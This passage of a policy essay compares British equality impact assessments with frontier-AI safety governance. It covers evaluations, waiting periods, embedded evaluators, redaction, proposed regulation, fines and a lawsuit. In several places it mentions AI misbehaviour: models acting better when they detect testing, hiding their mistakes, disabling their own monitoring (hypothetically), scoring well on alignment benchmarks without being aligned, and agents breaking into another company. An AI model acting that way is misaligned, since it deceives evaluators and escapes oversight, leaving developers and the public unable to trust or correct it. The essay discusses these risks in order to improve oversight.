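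Stein-Perlman was judging the published argument, and a company may have better reasons that it keeps private because publishing them would help an attacker. It can still say in advance what result would change its mind without revealing the test questions. Anthropic's trial for Opus 4 was more persuasive than most tests because its result changed what the company did. But even well-designed tests are becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better than in real use.

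## Which lessons of the equality record apply to frontier AI?

At both British councils and frontier AI developers, the people who write impact assessments usually want the project to go ahead, which gives them a reason to write weak ones. But a developer's mistakes can be much harder to reverse. A council that wrongly closes a day centre can open another, while a developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights.

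### Where the comparison breaks down

Competition makes delay riskier for an AI developer than for a council. A council that closes its day centre in June instead of April loses two months of savings, but no rival takes its residents in the meantime. A developer that spends two extra months on tests may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, unless every developer has to take the same care. This is a reason to put developers' duties in law instead of relying on promises, and it has no real equivalent in the equality record.

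Outsiders also find the evidence harder to use. Any councillor can understand that 75 people will have nowhere to go, but it takes training to judge what a model's score on a virology test means, and the public often cannot see the test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Few people would object to keeping instructions for a weapon private, but commercial secrecy mostly protects the company, and a reader cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph which reason applies.

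Equality law relies heavily on judges who act after the decision. The Independent Living Fund's users won their first case before the fund closed, so the court could still make the minister reconsider. A court could not reverse an epidemic that a frontier model had helped cause. The fund's users also had a right to sue, whereas only the attorney general can enforce the Californian and New York laws on frontier models. Someone already harmed by a model might have a claim under ordinary law, but someone worried about an upcoming release probably would not.

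Developers have one advantage over councils, which cannot run repeated trials of a decision such as closing a day centre. A developer can try a thousand dangerous requests on its model before anyone outside the company has used it. If developers could trust those tests, their assessments could be better than most equality assessments.

### What carries over

A developer's safety staff are in a similar position to Ruth, the imaginary official who had to look for faults in her own repairs app. They know far more about their subject than she does about disability, and many of them took the job to prevent harm. But a bad result can still delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for months.

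AI companies also choose their wording knowing that readers might use the document against them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research too much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read both versions. It calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

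Both versions may have been honest. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But small differences in wording matter when a company has promised to act at a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility that someone reading "not yet" would probably not have guessed.

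A finding also does not bind the people who receive it. The minister for disabled people could read that a fund user expected to become a prisoner at home and still close the fund. Similarly, a developer's executives can read that a model is dangerous and decide that their safeguards are good enough.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

British officials often started their assessments too late to change the policy. A developer can make the same mistake well before release if its researchers start using a new model that nobody has properly examined to build the next one. If the new model has an unnoticed fault, such as a habit of hiding its mistakes, it could help pass that fault on to the next model.

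For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although they can use it for safety and security work. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For legislation, Amodei suggests a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more capable than the last.

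Two weeks is short for a serious inquiry. METR's recent study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, and testers of GPT-4 reportedly needed two months to find some of its dangerous abilities. Investigations of that length would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. More staff would help somewhat. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, which 14 people could in theory do in two weeks. But some faults only appear after people have used a model for a while.

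A wait also achieves little unless somebody uses the time and can extend it. If testers discover on day 12 that a model sometimes disables its own monitoring, but the researchers still get the model on day 15, the wait has only delayed their access by two weeks. Under the voluntary version, Anthropic itself decides what to do about such a finding.

The boundaries would also be hard to enforce. An engineer might ask the model to speed up the software that tests safeguards, then find that the same technique speeds up all the company's training. If a law let developers decide what "significantly more capable" meant, one could make five improvements of 8% and call each one minor, even though they compound to 47%. Welsh officials had the same discretion when they screened their own policies.

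### Outsiders inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

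OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. OpenAI says it had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these assessors are embedded in the company. OpenAI set out the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk staff | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
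| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic's terms look stronger for METR, especially on redaction, which matters because a company can call almost anything confidential. A delay could also matter. If OpenAI released a model in March and an assessor agreed to hold back a critical report until May, customers would have used the model for two months before learning of the problem. But OpenAI has four assessors with different specialities, who are less likely to share a blind spot.

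METR's first big study at Anthropic shows how much redaction can hide. The study began in August, before Anthropic announced the October terms, and the company could remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions. Under the October terms, Anthropic might still be able to remove some of the same evidence by arguing that it concerns the design of its models.

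Redaction has not always been so heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. However, the report covered a month of internal use, not a particular release that METR could have asked a company to postpone.

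Some critics don't think METR can check Anthropic at all. A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close social ties to the people it was checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

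METR's reports since then count against the suggestion that it would go easy on its hosts. It told the public that Anthropic had removed key evidence and might have crossed its own threshold, and according to Bot Mutiny it took no payment for the study, only free use of Anthropic's models. But Gyges was right about authority, because METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, though a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave if it dislikes their findings. Unlike METR's staff, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who stopped officials at Homeland Security from editing her privacy assessments, held a post that Congress had created.

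### Replies, affected people and early publication

METR has had some success in getting risk reports corrected. It expected Anthropic to revise its February 2026 risk report, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. Together, they record the checker's influence better than most equality assessments do. But correcting a report is easier than reconsidering a decision, as British departments showed when they rewrote their impact assessments for the Regulatory Policy Committee and then went ahead with the policies.

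Anthropic seems to have no duty to answer METR's conclusion about the July models. A useful answer might be a signed statement from an executive: "METR thinks we may have crossed our warning threshold. We are continuing because we trust these three safeguards, and we will stop if any of them fails." Later evaluators could check whether the company kept that commitment.

A developer cannot consult everyone its model might harm, but it can consult people who would see the damage first, such as the staff who run a hospital's computers or the scientists who would have to identify a new virus. Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Hugging Face seems a sensible choice because it has experienced such an attack. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman,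 thinks evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Publication before the decision is probably the condition developers are furthest from meeting. Even under California's law, the public may not see a summary until the day of release. Developers could disclose more before then without publishing anything dangerous. Two months before a launch, a developer could announce which result would make it delay and which outside group would check that result. Critics would have time to object if the threshold for delay was too high, and the company would find it awkward to raise it later.

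### A power to stop training, and who would benefit

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on their own industry. Amodei's proposal was the only one with an enforcer. Its five parts would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

As Parekh explains them, a company would have to assess each frontier model when it began training the model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. Embedded evaluators would check that the company's safety practices worked as it described, and the waiting period would limit how soon a model could help build its successor. An agency would block models that crossed a capability threshold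 without matching improvements in safety and security. In September Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power companies could use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds, because a company can get past one by making its model safer.

The government could stop a training run as well as a release, which Parekh considers close to a licence to train. This power is much stronger than the Regulatory Policy Committee's red rating, which ministers can ignore. It would also cover the months of internal use that most release rules miss. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined procedure so that officials do not make arbitrary decisions in secret.

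OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that the essay includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Without those, each developer would still decide whether it had proved its own safeguards.

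David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by making the rules too expensive for new competitors to follow. The charge has some merit, because a newcomer that reached the frontier in 2028 would need approval that Anthropic never needed for its early models, and an agency short of experts might borrow its thresholds from Anthropic's own policies.

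But parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company that wanted a lenient regulator. A threshold affects the most capable model first, and that model may well be Anthropic's. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that following AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Businesses that seek regulation for their own protection usually want limits on stricter state laws and protection from liability if they comply.

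In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. His objection is a good reason for legislators to take evidence from Anthropic's competitors and critics before they write any thresholds, but it does not show that the thresholds are a bad idea. The president, whom Sacks advises, would normally have to sign a federal law, so a state may have to try the thresholds first.

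### Fines and the California lawsuit

The maximum fines in California and New York are small compared with what the largest AI companies earn. OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). At that rate, it earns enough to cover California's maximum of $1 million in under 11 minutes and New York's $3 million in about half an hour. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion.

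None of these fines would threaten the company's survival. Whether they would change its behaviour depends on what the company gains by breaking the rules and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a developer could make an extra $70 million by skipping two weeks of tests. California's $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught it every time. The EU's $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of being fined was above about 5%. But if the European Commission usually charged a tenth of the maximum, that chance would have to be above about 47%. The Commission has had the power to fine developers only since August, so nobody knows how it will use that power.

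A fine that is small relative to revenue may be large relative to profit, and a company can commit several violations at once. Besides paying fines, a developer may lose customers if a state publicly accuses it of recklessness.

California is also trying to hold OpenAI to account through the courts. On 16 November 2026 the state sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September and has called the break-in a "warning shot".

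Both sides could find support in that phrase. OpenAI can present the attack as a lesson it learned quickly, before anything worse happened. California can reply that a company running hacking tests on very capable agents should not have needed the warning. If the case goes far enough, the state may be able to demand internal documents. These would show what OpenAI's executives knew about the risk better than a system card does, and equality auditors in Wales rarely had evidence that good.

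The threat of a later lawsuit can also make assessments worse. If an employee writes a memo in June saying that the agents might escape, and they escape in July, the memo helps to prove that the attack was foreseeable. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer vaguer memos. But saying nothing is also risky, because a company that never considered an obvious danger looks careless.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause, but thinks liability alone is not enough because it gives them too little incentive to avoid that harm. One reason is that a company can lose only what it has. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, and the developer would have little financial reason to worry about the rest.

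### Would new duties only produce more paper?

The best argument that mandated assessments of frontier AI would become box-ticking starts with gaps in the science. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies too early. The companies do not make structured claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

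After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. If specialists with that access cannot be more precise, a state official with a redacted summary can do little except check that every heading has some text under it. Companies would hire people to write that text, perhaps taking them away from safety research. Detailed rules did not stop Welsh officials from writing late, thin equality assessments.

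But some duties would have an effect even if every document were poor. During a 60-day wait, a company's researchers cannot use the new model. An embedded evaluator with a legal right to stay can notice that employees are ignoring a safeguard the report describes. Where an agency can block training, the company has to show that its safeguards are adequate, so uncertainty counts against going ahead. The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in *Bridges* when it refused to let the police rely on the absence of evidence they had never looked for.

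The companies' voluntary precautions are no substitute, since a company can drop them when a competitor catches up. Cotra's objection also partly supports a different kind of duty. A law could require a developer to state in advance, in terms an outsider can check, what it believes about a model and what evidence would prove it wrong. Anthropic might have had to commit to treating any speed-up above 1.8 as a crossed threshold, which would have made it much harder to describe an indicator of 1.97 as "not yet".

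This reply works better for waiting periods, access and the power to block than for rules that require another report. But an agency that wrongly blocked a model for six months could delay a useful drug as well as a dangerous weapon, and its officials would probably get more blame for a disaster they had allowed than for a cure they had delayed. Legislators could limit the harm from wrongful blocks by setting a deadline for each decision and letting companies appeal.
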